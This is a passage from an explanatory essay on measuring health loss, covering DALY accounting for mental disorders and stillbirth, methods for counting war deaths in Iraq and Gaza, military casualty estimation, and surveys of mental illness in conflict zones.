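The highest estimate depends on the assumption that mental disorders cause the extra deaths. Poverty, for example, could make people more likely both to develop a mental disorder and to die young. Arias and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding may bias their result, and they give a range of 277 to 608 million DALYs.

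Correcting how one kind of loss is counted can also mislead if researchers leave another uncorrected. *Disease burden of mental disorders among children and adolescents* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimated the burden among 6- to 17-year-olds in the Chinese province of Liaoning. Attributing suicides to mental disorders raised the years of life lost from 130 to 1,698. But many of the children had more than one disorder, and adjusting for this removed over 10,000 years lived with disability. With both corrections, the total burden fell by 11.9%. A group campaigning for more mental health funding would have an incentive to mention only the suicide correction.

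Ferrari and colleagues took what is probably the most sensible approach, leaving each death under its original cause and reporting separately how many deaths mental disorders had contributed to. The GBD already treats risk factors this way, and its 2010 round linked about 3.5 million YLLs from heart disease to major depression, according to *Excess mortality from mental, neurological and substance use disorders*. The Mental Disorder Collaborators call extending this work a priority, but their headline figures still show 237 deaths.

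### Health loss and other losses

The GBD measures lost health, not lost welfare, so its figures miss some of the effects of mental disorders on society, including those on carers, employers and public budgets, as the Mental Disorder Collaborators acknowledge. If a woman gives up her job to look after a brother with schizophrenia, the GBD counts his illness. It would also count her clinical depression if she developed it, but it doesn't count her lost career or years of worry.

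Grief is not one of the 12 categories of mental disorder in the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), so a parent's suffering after a child dies adds to the total only if the parent develops a listed condition, such as major depression. Infertility is on the list, but its disability weight in the 2010 round was 0.011, so ten years of it came to about a tenth of a disability-adjusted life year (DALY). That may be a fair measure of the loss of health, but it reflects very little of how much a couple wanted a child.

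Humiliation and violations of people's rights also count only through their effects on health. The GBD treats bullying, sexual violence against children and violence by intimate partners as risk factors for mental disorders, and together they explain about 18% of the DALYs from those disorders. If classmates humiliate a child every day for a year and the child never develops a listed illness, the measured harm is zero. If the police jail someone without trial, the measured harm is also zero unless the person is injured, dies or develops an illness such as post-traumatic stress disorder, which the GBD counts as an anxiety disorder.

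A measure of health does not have to measure everything bad. Adding lost income to the DALY, for example, would make the same illness count for more in a well-paid person than in a poor one. It would also make it harder to tell how much of the total doctors could reduce. Leaving a right out doesn't imply that the right is worthless, since governments can protect it by law.

Adding rights to the DALY could weaken them. Once unlawful imprisonment has a weight, curing enough illnesses would justify it. A legal ban works more like the minimum levels in the recommender example, which no gain elsewhere could override.

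The defense is much weaker when officials use DALYs as their only objective. Suppose a ministry can pay either for a service that gives carers a week off or for more treatment of back pain. If it compares the two only by DALYs averted, the carers' service will usually rank lower, because most of what carers gain is rest, company and time, which DALYs don't count. The ministry would be treating a reasonable measure of health as a measure of everything its budget could achieve.

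### Stillbirth

The most difficult boundary is birth. In the GBD's 2015 round, the standard life expectancy of a newborn was 86.6 years, so a baby who died minutes after birth added 86.6 DALYs (Campbell, 2025, *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions*). If the same baby had died during labor, the death would have been a stillbirth and added none. GBD researchers estimate stillbirths separately but do not include them in DALYs.

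This can make a good program look harmful. Suppose better care during labor prevents 100 stillbirths, but five of those babies die soon after birth. The recorded burden rises by 433 DALYs, even though 95 more babies survive. If stillbirths counted the same way as newborn deaths, the program would avert more than 8,200 DALYs. A hospital judged on DALYs would also have an incentive to misreport, because recording a newborn's death as a stillbirth would remove 86.6 DALYs from its total.

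One proposal is to count late stillbirths the same as newborn deaths. There are roughly two million stillbirths a year, so this would add about 170 million DALYs, nearly as many as all mental disorders combined. Another is to give fetal deaths a partial value that rises during pregnancy. Both require deciding when to start counting, and countries already disagree about how many weeks of pregnancy separate a stillbirth from a miscarriage. A rule that assigned lost years to every fetal death would also assign them to abortions, which many people would reject.

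Whether to include stillbirths depends partly on why anyone should want to minimize DALYs. Campbell, a philosopher, considers three possible reasons and finds a problem with each. Campbell's paper does not discuss stillbirth, but all three reasons are relevant to it.

One reason to avert DALYs is that doing so makes particular individuals healthier. This strongly supports counting a death during labor, because the baby already exists and better care would have saved that same baby. But it does not explain the value of some other programs. During the Zika outbreak of 2015 and 2016, health agencies advised some couples to delay pregnancy because infection could cause microcephaly, which leaves a child with a small head and an underdeveloped brain. Couples who waited had different children from the ones they would otherwise have had. The advice may have averted many DALYs, but it did not make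 any child healthier than that child would have been without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

A second possible reason is that averting DALYs brings the population closer to an ideal in which everyone lives a long life in full health. This explains the Zika advice, because on this view it doesn't matter which children are born. But it also implies that adding almost anyone to the population is bad, since almost everyone falls short of the ideal. In Campbell's example, treating a couple's infertility averts 5 DALYs for the couple, but the resulting child dies at 80, which adds 6.6. The treatment counts as a net harm of 1.6 DALYs. The GBD's actual method would give a larger net harm, because remaining life expectancy at 80 is more than 6.6 years.

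This reasoning also implies that preventing stillbirths is wrong, as long as stillbirths are left off the list. A baby who survives and dies at 80 adds at least 6.6 DALYs to the total, while a stillborn baby adds none. Counting each stillbirth as 86.6 DALYs reverses the result.

The last reason to avert DALYs is that doing so increases the total number of healthy years people live. By this reasoning, preventing a stillbirth has great value, but so does conceiving an extra child. A couple who decided against having a baby would forgo about as many healthy years as a newborn death takes away. Most people do not consider that decision a health loss at all, and many are neutral about creating healthy people even though they want existing people to be healthy. Campbell still thinks this is the best reason to use when judging threats of human extinction. The second reason could even favor extinction,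 because a surviving population would keep adding DALYs from illness for centuries.

The strongest case for including stillbirths rests on the loss to a particular individual. It is hard to see how that loss could be zero just before birth and 86.6 years just after. It is also hard to believe that a miscarriage at six weeks is as great a loss as the death of a newborn. A value that rises during pregnancy avoids both results, though nobody has an uncontroversial way to set it.

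### What the list has made visible

Although the GBD leaves some harms out, it has made others much easier to see. If researchers ranked causes only by deaths, mental disorders would be close to the bottom, with 237 deaths. Counting illness as well as deaths makes them the fifth-largest of the 22 cause groups in 2023, with 6.1% of all DALYs, and the largest source of YLDs.

Anxiety disorders and major depression account for about 60% of the DALYs from mental disorders, mostly because they are common. Schizophrenia accounts for another 10%, despite making up only about 2% of cases, because its disability weights are very high. The burden per person is highest among 15- to 19-year-olds, who would get little attention in a ranking by deaths because few of them die.

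Mental disorders rose from 12th in 1990 to fifth. Counting illness did not cause the rise, since researchers estimated both years the same way. The Mental Disorder Collaborators attribute it partly to a larger and older population, to fewer deaths from infections and other conditions that mostly kill children, and to higher rates of anxiety and depression, especially since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They also advise caution about the trend, because 75 countries and territories had no data and most of the recent surveys that show an increase come from rich countries. They use a statistical model to estimate the burden in places without surveys, since a blank would look like an absence of illness.

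Readers can also use the figures to compare need with spending. Mental illness received about 0.5% of health spending in low-income countries and 0.4% of international health aid, according to Vigo and colleagues. They compare those shares with their own estimate that mental illness accounts for 13% of DALYs, but the gap is large even on the GBD's narrower list, where the share is about 7%.

Advocates can now show that gap to governments, but most people who need treatment still do not receive it. The Mental Disorder Collaborators report that only 9% of people with major depression received minimally adequate treatment in 2021, and that in 90 countries fewer than 5% did.

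## Counting the dead and injured in war

Almost everyone would put violent death on a list of harms, so the main difficulty with deaths in war is counting them. For the first 40 months after the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a project that tracks news reports recorded 47,668 violent deaths of civilians. A survey put all violent deaths in the same period at 601,027. If each person lost 45 years of life, the two figures differ by about 25 million years of life lost (YLL), even if everyone agrees on which harms to list and how to weight them.

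### Three ways to count deaths

The simplest method is to record each death as evidence of it appears. The Iraq Body Count, the project behind the lower figure, works mainly from news reports and adds information from morgues, hospitals, charities and the US military. Its staff try not to count anyone twice. For example, they subtract the Baghdad deaths they have already recorded from the Baghdad morgue's monthly total before adding it to their count (Spagat 2024, *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*).

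Health ministries can also keep lists based on the bodies that reach hospitals. The economist Michael Spagat told DW that the list in Gaza gives names, ID numbers, ages and sexes, so outsiders can check it. But these counts miss any death that nobody reports. They also depend on institutions that war damages, so destroying a hospital can lower the recorded toll.

A household survey can find deaths that never reached a list. Researchers choose small areas at random, giving populous areas a higher chance, and then choose a group of households in each, called a cluster. Interviewers ask who lived in the household before the war and what has happened to each person since. The researchers scale up the answers to the whole population. To estimate how many deaths the war caused, they compare death rates before and during it:

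$$\text{excess deaths}=(r_1-r_0)\times N\times t$$

Here $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the yearly death rates per person before and during the war, $N$ is the population and $t$ is the number of years.

Surveying households in clusters reduces travel, which helps when travel is dangerous. But violence is concentrated in particular places, so one cluster can dominate the result. In a 2004 survey of Iraq, about half of the violent deaths came from a single cluster in Falluja. Without that cluster, the estimate was at least 98,000 excess deaths (95% interval 8,000 to 194,000), according to *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006).

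The third method, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many deaths are on none of them. With two lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ names, of which $m$ are on both, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a hospital list of deaths has 500 names, a list of obituaries has 300, and 150 names are on both, so the hospital list includes half of the people with obituaries. If it also includes half of everyone who died, there were 1,000 deaths. The two lists together name 650 people, so 350 deaths would be on neither.

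This assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If families tend to publish an obituary after a hospital confirms the death, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 200 shared names instead of 150, the estimate falls to 750. If families mostly publish obituaries for people who never reached a hospital, the overlap might be only 100, and the estimate rises to 1,500. Spelling mistakes can also hide matches and inflate the estimate. A third list lets researchers model some of the dependence between lists, but they still have to make an assumption about the people on none of them.

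### Two surveys of Iraq

Burnham and colleagues, who produced the estimate of 601,027, surveyed Iraq in mid-2006. They picked districts at random, then a main street in each district, then a residential street that crossed it. Interviewers started at a random house on that street and went door to door until they had spoken to 40 households. They didn't use GPS to choose sites because they feared people would think the device was for guiding air strikes or detonating a bomb.

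The survey found that the death rate had risen from 5.5 to 13.3 per 1,000 people a year. For a population of about 26 million, this came to 654,965 excess deaths, with an interval from 392,979 to 942,636. The estimate of violent deaths was based on 300 deaths in the sample, so each one represented about 2,000. Interviewers asked for a death certificate in 545 cases and saw one in 501.

Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization (WHO) ran a larger survey in 2006 and 2007. The Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group (2008), which reported the results in *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006*, estimated 151,000 violent deaths over the same period.

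| | Survey of mid-2006 | Survey of 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|
| Households interviewed | 1,849 | 9,345 |
| Clusters | 47 | 971 |
| Violent deaths | 601,027 | 151,000 |
| 95% range | 426,369–793,663 | 104,000–223,000 |
| Violent deaths per day, June 2005 to June 2006 | 925 | 126 |
| Share of violent deaths in Baghdad | 26% | 54% |
| Non-violent deaths per day | 416 | 372 |

The two surveys' ranges for violent deaths are so far apart that chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. The surveys roughly agree on non-violent deaths, which suggests that at least one of them mismeasured violent deaths.

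The higher estimate has held up worse. Critics argue that starting from main streets led interviewers to unusually violent places. One cluster also included 24 violent deaths from July 2006, after the survey period had ended. Spagat, a longtime critic of the survey, estimates that these deaths added about 50,000 to the total. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Gilbert Burnham for refusing to disclose essential facts about the methods. Johns Hopkins University suspended Burnham because the team had collected identifying information after promising not to. Spagat also cites evidence of fabricated data, which the university did not investigate.

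The lower estimate depends on large adjustments. Security problems kept interviewers out of 115 of the 1,086 planned clusters. The researchers assumed that the missing clusters in Baghdad were four times as violent as the ones they had reached, which made the ratio of Baghdad's death rate to that of other violent provinces match the ratio in the Iraq Body Count. This and a smaller adjustment for Anbar province raised the violent death rate from 0.80 to 1.09 per 1,000 people a year. They then assumed that households had failed to report 35% of deaths, which raised the rate to 1.67. Without these adjustments, the estimate would be about 72,000 violent deaths.

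Spagat thinks the first adjustment may be too large, because news reports probably cover Baghdad better than other places. He also considers the argument for the second adjustment weak. The study group itself warned that one method behind the second adjustment assumes a stable population, which Iraq did not have. The true figure is probably much closer to 150,000 than to 600,000. Spagat finds that the Iraq Body Count agrees well with the better surveys once it includes combatants.

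### The death toll in Gaza

In Gaza the dispute is mostly about how many deaths the health ministry has missed since the war began on October 7, 2023. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used capture-recapture to estimate deaths from injuries up to June 30, 2024. They compared lists from hospitals, social media obituaries and an online form that the ministry opened in January 2024 for families to report deaths. They fitted several models, each with different assumptions about how the lists depended on one another, and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths, with an interval from 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, about 41% fewer (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, *Gaza*).

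Two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the estimate was not fully independent of the figures it was checking. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a household survey in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (2026). In the week around New Year 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households in 200 areas and asked about 9,729 people who had lived in those households the day before the war, plus babies born since. They could not enter the north, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed families displaced from those places in shelters and tents farther south.

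The survey estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to January 5, 2025, with an interval from 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure was 49,090, about 35% lower. Another 12,200 people were missing, and Spagat and colleagues treated all of them as alive. The survey also left out families with no surviving adult to interview, and it may have missed higher death rates among people who had stayed in the inaccessible areas.

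The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin then reanalyzed the survey's public data. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, they cite GPS records that show teams covering only small parts of their areas. In The Jewish Chronicle's *Why the Lancet study suggesting a far higher Gaza death toll is deeply flawed* (2026), Zlochin reports that one team did about 8% of the interviews but recorded a quarter of the violent deaths. In one place it found deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away found none. The first team and one other also reported unusually small households with few children.

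Spagat and colleagues had noticed the first team's high death count. They reported that the team had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and that its results were no different when a supervisor was present. Where the team worked could explain the high death count, but it is a less convincing explanation for the small households, because the survey recorded households as they were before the war.

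The critique gives good reason to doubt the figure of 75,200 but little reason to think the ministry exaggerated. Excluding the first team lowers the estimate to 64,100, and excluding both lowers it to roughly 60,000, which Zlochin says puts the ministry's count within the survey's margin of error. If 60,000 is right, the ministry missed about 18% of violent deaths. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting by the ministry.

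*Retrospective Mortality Survey in Gaza* (2025), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), suggests an even smaller gap. In early 2025, interviewers asked 436 of MSF's Palestinian staff about 2,523 household members. Of the deaths from injuries for which families gave an ID number, 88% were on the ministry's list. But MSF's staff may be better than most families at getting a death registered, and their households were not typical, with about 15 deaths per 1,000 people a year compared with 40 in Spagat and colleagues' survey.

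By December 5, 2026, the reported toll had reached 74,812, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026). It includes deaths after the October 2025 ceasefire, which numbered 1,369 by mid-September, according to PNN's *1,369 Palestinians Killed in Gaza Since Cease-Fire Took Effect, Medical Sources Say* (2026). The new total is very close to the survey's 75,200 only by coincidence, since the survey stopped counting 23 months earlier.

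### Deaths from disease, hunger and lost care

War also kills people indirectly. A diabetic may die after running out of insulin, or a baby may die because the nearest maternity ward has closed. Only some counting methods include these deaths.

| Method | Violent deaths | Indirect deaths | Likely omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident count | Yes, if someone reports them | Rarely | Deaths in places with few reporters |
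| Hospital or ministry list | Yes, if someone registers them | Only if the list accepts them | Bodies under rubble |
| Household survey | Yes | Yes, as a rise above the normal death rate | Families with no survivors |
| Capture-recapture | Yes | Only if the lists include them | People with no chance of being listed |

Gaza's official list covers violent deaths, and MSF found that it included none of the non-violent deaths in the families MSF surveyed. Jamaluddine and colleagues' capture-recapture study also covered only deaths from injuries, so it could not show how many people had died of hunger or untreated disease, however well its models worked.

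Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths in Gaza and subtracted the roughly 7,700 they would have expected without a war. This left 8,540 excess deaths (interval 4,540 to 12,500), or about one indirect death for every nine violent ones. An earlier projection suggested there could be four indirect deaths for every violent one.

A very high death rate in a small group may barely change the total for a population. One study found that about 40% of dialysis patients had died or left Gaza. Spagat and colleagues calculate that if there were 1,000 to 2,000 such patients and 40% died, this would add 400 to 800 deaths to the total. A planner who looked only at the total might therefore give dialysis a low priority.

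No standard ratio lets researchers infer indirect deaths from violent ones. Spagat and colleagues note that a record of the Kosovo war of 1998–99 lists only 281 of 13,517 deaths as indirect, whereas in Yemen between 2015 and 2019 about a third of excess deaths were not due to direct combat. The ratio also changes during a war. Experts declared a famine in Gaza City in August 2025, seven months after the survey, and Spagat and colleagues think the share of non-violent deaths has probably risen. MSF found that 68% of household members with a chronic illness had gone without treatment at some point, and the longest gap averaged nearly 120 days. Some deaths resulting from these gaps may come years later.

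The pre-war death rate is another source of error. In Iraq, Burnham and colleagues found no significant rise in non-violent deaths, while the Iraq Family Health Survey found a rise from 3.07 to 4.92 per 1,000 people a year. Some of that rise may come from better reporting of recent deaths, because households are more likely to leave out older ones. Comparisons with neighboring countries suggested that the survey had missed over half of adult deaths from before the invasion. If the whole rise were real, the war would have killed more people indirectly than violently, since the increase of 1.85 is larger than the survey's violent death rate of 1.09 before adjustment for unreported deaths.

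### Lasting injury

Researchers know much less about the injured. *Death toll from Israeli war of genocide in Gaza rises to 74,795* (Alsaidi, 2026) puts the number of injured in Gaza at 176,370 at the end of November 2026. That total counts a broken finger the same as a severed spinal cord, so by itself it is a poor measure of how much health people have lost. To calculate years lived with disability (YLD), researchers would also need to know the kind of injury and how long its effects last.

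The WHO estimated in September 2024 that about a quarter of the injured would need ongoing rehabilitation. *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* reports that the estimate included about 15,000 limb injuries, 3,000 to 4,000 amputations, over 2,000 major head and spinal cord injuries, and over 2,000 major burns. If the same share applied to the latest total, about 44,000 people would need ongoing rehabilitation, though the mix of injuries may have changed since 2024.

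Evidence from other wars also suggests that long-term disability is common. In Baghdad, 39% of conflict-related injuries in the decade after the 2003 invasion were fatal and 56% caused life-changing disability. In Syria, 14.9% of households reported at least one disability from violence in each year between 2011 and 2020.

Hospital figures also leave out people who never get treatment. In MSF's survey, 7% of household members had been injured, and 14% of those had received no care. Mental injuries are even easier to miss, because few people go to an emergency room for them during a war.

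### Expected deaths in military planning

Surveys and lists count people after they die, but commanders also estimate civilian deaths before an attack. A public instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out a method for this, called collateral damage estimation. Planners look for civilian buildings within range of a weapon's effects and check whether a different weapon, angle or time of day would spare them. If civilians would still be at risk, they estimate the casualties. In simplified form, the calculation is

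$$\text{expected casualties}=\sum_b p_b\,c_b$$

where $p_b$ is the number of people likely to be in building $b$ and $c_b$ is the share of them that the weapon would probably kill or injure. If a building holds 20 people by day and 60 at night, and the share is a quarter, the estimate is 5 casualties for a daytime strike and 15 for one at night. When an estimate exceeds a set threshold, a more senior commander has to approve the strike.

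The instruction warns that actual results may differ from the estimate. The method does not account for unknown people walking or driving past, or for later deaths caused by damaged infrastructure. Bombing an empty water pumping station at night could have an expected casualty count of zero, even if people later died from drinking dirty water. A household survey might find those deaths, but only after the decision to bomb.

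The legal test is broader than this calculation. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the expected military advantage. It lists loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects, but it gives no weights for these harms and sets no maximum number of deaths, so an attack can be unlawful even if the estimate falls below a military's own threshold.

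Lawyers disagree about whether "injury" includes mental injury. Those who would include it point out that the treaty does not say "physical injury", and that severe trauma can disable someone as badly as a wound. Their opponents reply that the same treaty protects the "physical or mental health" of detainees, so its drafters would have mentioned mental harm here if they had meant to include it. They also argue that almost every attack frightens civilians, and that a commander cannot predict who will become ill.

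The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a position between the two. It excludes stress and fear from collateral damage but elsewhere accepts that severe mental suffering can be equivalent to injury. This seems the most workable reading, because it answers the objection that every attack causes fear, and commanders can expect some people to become ill without knowing which ones. They would still need usable estimates of how many, which the US casualty calculation does not provide.

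Public information about AI in these decisions is limited. The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to help recommend targets. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing unnamed intelligence officers, described software that estimated how many civilians were in a home. The officers said it took the number of people who lived there before the war and lowered it by the share of the neighborhood's residents who had left. If half had left, the software would count five people in a house that had held ten before the war.

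Such an estimate could be fairly accurate for a whole neighborhood but badly wrong for a single house, since families often leave or stay together. The Israeli military disputed the outlets' account and said its officers assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It has not published data that would let outsiders compare those estimates with the number of people the strikes killed.

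## Measuring mental suffering in war

A survey team can check a reported death by asking to see the certificate, but it has no such check for mental illness. Researchers have to decide which states of mind count as an illness and then work out who has one, and their results vary widely. *Prevalence of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress in war- and conflict-afflicted areas* (Lim, Tam and colleagues, 2022) reports rates of post-traumatic stress from 3.9% to 69% across surveys of people exposed to war.

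Most of this research concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Psychiatrists diagnose it in people who have faced death, serious injury or sexual violence and who afterwards relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly alert. Depression is the only other disorder with a comparably large literature.

### One person in five

In 2005 the WHO published estimates of how common mental disorders are in emergencies. Aid agencies and journalists repeated them for years, although the estimates had no margins of error and did not come from a systematic review. *New WHO prevalence estimates of mental disorders in conflict settings* (Charlson, van Ommeren and colleagues, 2019) replaced them with estimates from 129 studies in 39 countries. Each study surveyed the general population of a place that had armed conflict within the previous ten years. The new estimates left out refugees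 who had resettled in rich countries.

An estimated 22.1% of people in places affected by war have depression, an anxiety disorder, PTSD, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia at any given time. The Global Burden of Disease study's figure for the whole world was about 7%.

| Severity of disorder | Share of population | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 13.0% | 10.3–16.2% |
| Moderate | 4.0% | 2.9–5.5% |
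| Severe | 5.1% | 4.0–6.5% |
| Total | 22.1% | 18.8–25.7% |

At these rates, a city of a million people would have 221,000 people with a disorder, 91,000 of them with a moderate or severe one. An aid agency that quoted 221,000 as the demand for psychiatric care would probably be overstating it.

The split by severity is less certain than it looks in the table. The team had no figures for how severe PTSD usually is, so they assumed it has the same mix of mild and severe cases that the GBD uses for anxiety disorders. Santomauro, Purcell and colleagues (2023) point out that the GBD's severity figures for many disorders come from a survey of a single rich country. The figures for anxiety disorders come from a 1997 Australian survey. If anxiety after a war tends to be worse than anxiety in Australia, the mild row of the table includes too many people.

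The review found almost no evidence on psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. It drew on 96 studies of PTSD but only two of schizophrenia and none of bipolar disorder. A survey of displaced people in South Darfur found schizophrenia in 4.1% of them, while one in Timor-Leste found it in 0.34%. Charlson and colleagues therefore used the world averages, 0.3% for schizophrenia and 0.6% for bipolar disorder, which in effect assumes that war causes neither. They warn that their estimates may be too low.

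The assumption could greatly affect the estimates. If the rate in Darfur were typical, the share of people with a severe disorder would rise from 5.1% to about 9%. With an illustrative disability weight of 0.6, the extra cases of schizophrenia would add about 23 YLDs per 1,000 people each year. That is nearly as many as the 24.8 per 1,000 that Charlson and colleagues estimated for depression, which causes 4.6 per 1,000 worldwide. One survey of displaced people is weak evidence about other wars, but nobody had the data to rule out a large effect.

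Anxiety disorders caused 23.2 YLDs per 1,000 people, compared with 3.5 worldwide. The 23.2 figure includes PTSD, the most studied disorder of all, which has no burden estimate of its own because the GBD did not assess it separately. People with PTSD made up about 70% of those with any anxiety disorder, and the team assumed that both groups had the same mix of severity, so PTSD would account for about 16 of the 23.2 YLDs.

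Even the choice of which populations to include depended partly on death counts. The team used the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which defines conflict as fighting between opposing forces that passes a threshold number of deaths, and the Political Terror Scale, which rates how badly states violate human rights. A study qualified only if the Uppsala database recorded a conflict in the place it covered. People who lived for years with curfews, raids and detention but few recorded deaths could therefore fall outside the review, however poor their mental health was.

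### Why questionnaires find more cases

In a diagnostic interview, an interviewer works through the criteria for a disorder with each person. With a symptom scale, which is quicker, people mark how often they have had each problem on a list, such as nightmares, and anyone who scores above a cut-off counts as a probable case. Charlson and colleagues found that symptom scales gave rates about 1.5 to 2 times as high as diagnostic tools did. An earlier analysis, *Post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression in conflict-affected populations* (Charlson, Flaxman and colleagues, 2016), put the ratio at 1.7 for PTSD and 2.6 for depression.

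One reason is that most scales do not ask whether the symptoms disrupt a person's life. Another is that when most people do not have a disorder, even a fairly accurate scale raises many false alarms. The rate it measures is

$$p\,s+(1-p)(1-c)$$

where $p$ is the true rate, $s$ is the share of people with the disorder whom the scale identifies, and $c$ is the share of people without it whom the scale correctly clears.

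Suppose 15% of people in a war zone have PTSD, and a scale correctly classifies 85% of people with PTSD and 85% of people without it. The scale will correctly identify 12.75% of the population as having PTSD and wrongly identify another 12.75%. The measured rate will be 25.5%, which is 1.7 times the true rate, and half of the people identified won't have PTSD.

If researchers used the same scale in a peaceful region where the true rate is 4%, they would measure 17.8%. PTSD is almost four times as common in the war zone, but the scale makes it look only 1.4 times as common. A symptom scale can therefore overstate how much illness there is in a war zone while understating how much of it the war caused. No single correction factor works everywhere, because the size of the error depends on how common the disorder is.

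The gap between methods also varies by disorder. *The Mental Health Costs of Armed Conflicts* (Carpiniello, 2023) summarizes a review led by Henkelmann of refugees in rich countries. The rate of anxiety disorders was 42% when measured by questionnaire and 13% when measured by diagnostic interview. For PTSD the figures were much closer, at 37% and 29%.

A high score on a PTSD checklist can be hard to interpret. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder among civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir* (Sakeena, Pervez and Lolansen, 2026) reviewed 16 studies from the region, where an insurgency against Indian rule began in 1989. Community surveys found PTSD in 15.9% to 24.5% of adults, while a checklist gave rates of up to 49.8% among college students. Some of that difference may be real, because the students were a different population. The reviewers declined to average the rates, and they call people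 who pass a checklist's cut-off "probable" cases.

The psychologists Eagle and Kaminer developed the idea of continuous traumatic stress for places where the danger has not ended. A man who lies awake listening for a raid has a symptom of PTSD if the raids stopped ten years ago, but he may be right to listen if soldiers raided the next street last week. A checklist that records only whether he has trouble sleeping gives him the same score in both cases.

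### Why the pooled estimates disagree

Reviewers who combine these surveys reach very different averages. Carpiniello reports that Fazel and colleagues found PTSD in 9% of refugees in Western countries in 2005, while Steel and colleagues found it in 30.6% of refugees and other conflict-affected people in 2009. Morina, Hoppen and Priebe (2020), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, put the rate at 24% among adults in regions that have been through a war. The table compares these results with those of Lim's team and of the two analyses led by Charlson.

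| Year of review | Population | How researchers identified cases | PTSD | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Refugees in Western countries | Interviews, large studies only | 9% | 5% |
| 2009 | Refugees and others affected by conflict | Interviews and questionnaires, unadjusted | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| 2016 | General population, all ages | Both, adjusted toward interviews | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| 2019 | General population, all ages | Both, adjusted toward interviews | 15.3% | 10.8% |
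| 2020 | General population, adults | Interviews, random samples only | 24% | 23% |
| 2022 | Civilians and soldiers | Interviews and questionnaires | 23.5% | 28.9% |

Differences in method explain much of the variation in reported rates. In the 2009 review, rates were higher in studies with small samples, non-random samples or self-report questionnaires. In the 2016 analysis, adjustment changed the averages substantially. Before adjustment, they were 30.0% for PTSD and 20.2% for depression, fairly close to the 2009 results.

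Dividing 20.2% by 2.6, the ratio for depression scales, gives 7.8%. If every study of depression had used a scale, the choice of instrument alone could explain almost all of the fall to 7.6%. For PTSD, the same calculation gives 17.6%, so the rest of the fall to 12.9% must come from other parts of the model, which also adjusted for age, time since the conflict and how much violence people had experienced.

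Measuring instruments cannot fully explain the high figures, because those from 2020 are high even though they come from structured interviews. Morina and colleagues looked only at adults and defined a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, so they may have studied more severe wars. But Carpiniello reports that a later analysis by Hoppen and colleagues found no clear link between a war's intensity and the rate of PTSD or depression, which counts against that explanation.

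The PTSD estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the top of the 2019 range (9.9% to 23.5%) is close to 24%. The 2019 range for depression reaches only 14.2%, far below 23%, and nobody seems to have explained the gap.

An average can also fail to match any of the groups it covers. Lim and colleagues put anxiety at 30.7% across everyone exposed to war, but the rate was 38.6% among civilians and 16.2% among soldiers. Only five of their 41 studies of anxiety took place during a war. In *Long-term mental health of war-refugees*, Bogic, Njoku and Priebe (2015) found PTSD rates from 4.4% to 86% among people who had fled at least five years earlier, with lower rates in the better studies. They didn't report an overall rate because they thought it would be misleading.

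None of this casts doubt on the link between war and PTSD. *National and regional prevalence of posttraumatic stress disorder in sub-Saharan Africa* (Ng, Stevenson and colleagues, 2020) found probable PTSD in 30% of people in regions exposed to conflict and 8% elsewhere. The 25 studies it drew on came from only 10 of sub-Saharan Africa's 48 countries, so the comparison leaves out most of the region's wars.

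Estimates of the worldwide total are much less reliable. Morina and colleagues calculate that about 350 million adult war survivors have PTSD, depression or both, compared with about 6 million refugees. They reached this figure by applying rates from war-affected regions to every adult in 47 countries that had a war between 1989 and 2015, including people who lived far from the fighting and people who moved there after it ended. Morina and colleagues are probably right that most survivors with these disorders never become refugees, since the difference is so large, but 350 million is best read as an upper estimate.

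### What happens to war in the GBD

The GBD is prone to the opposite error. Its researchers want national averages, so they accept only surveys that represent the general population and exclude surveys of groups at unusually high or low risk. This would probably rule out a survey of a refugee camp, though a national survey in a country at war could qualify.

This rule is reasonable, because treating a camp as typical of a whole country would badly inflate the country's rate. But it can make a local catastrophe hard to see. Suppose 2 million people in a country of 100 million live in a war zone, and 10.8% of them have depression, compared with 3% of everyone else. The national rate is about 3.2%. Someone who saw only that figure would not know that one region needed more than three times as much care per person as the rest of the country.

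In 2016, Charlson and colleagues reported that the GBD's estimate of major depression for several countries in their data was lower than their own average for conflict-affected populations. They noted that fighting often affects only part of a country and that national surveys tend to underrepresent people in the affected areas.

Where surveys are scarce, the Global Burden of Disease study's statistical model estimates rates of mental disorders from other facts about a place. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* includes the death rate from war and other shocks among these facts, but only for major depression. For anxiety disorders, it uses deaths from COVID-19 and the share of people who reported worry in the Gallup World Poll.

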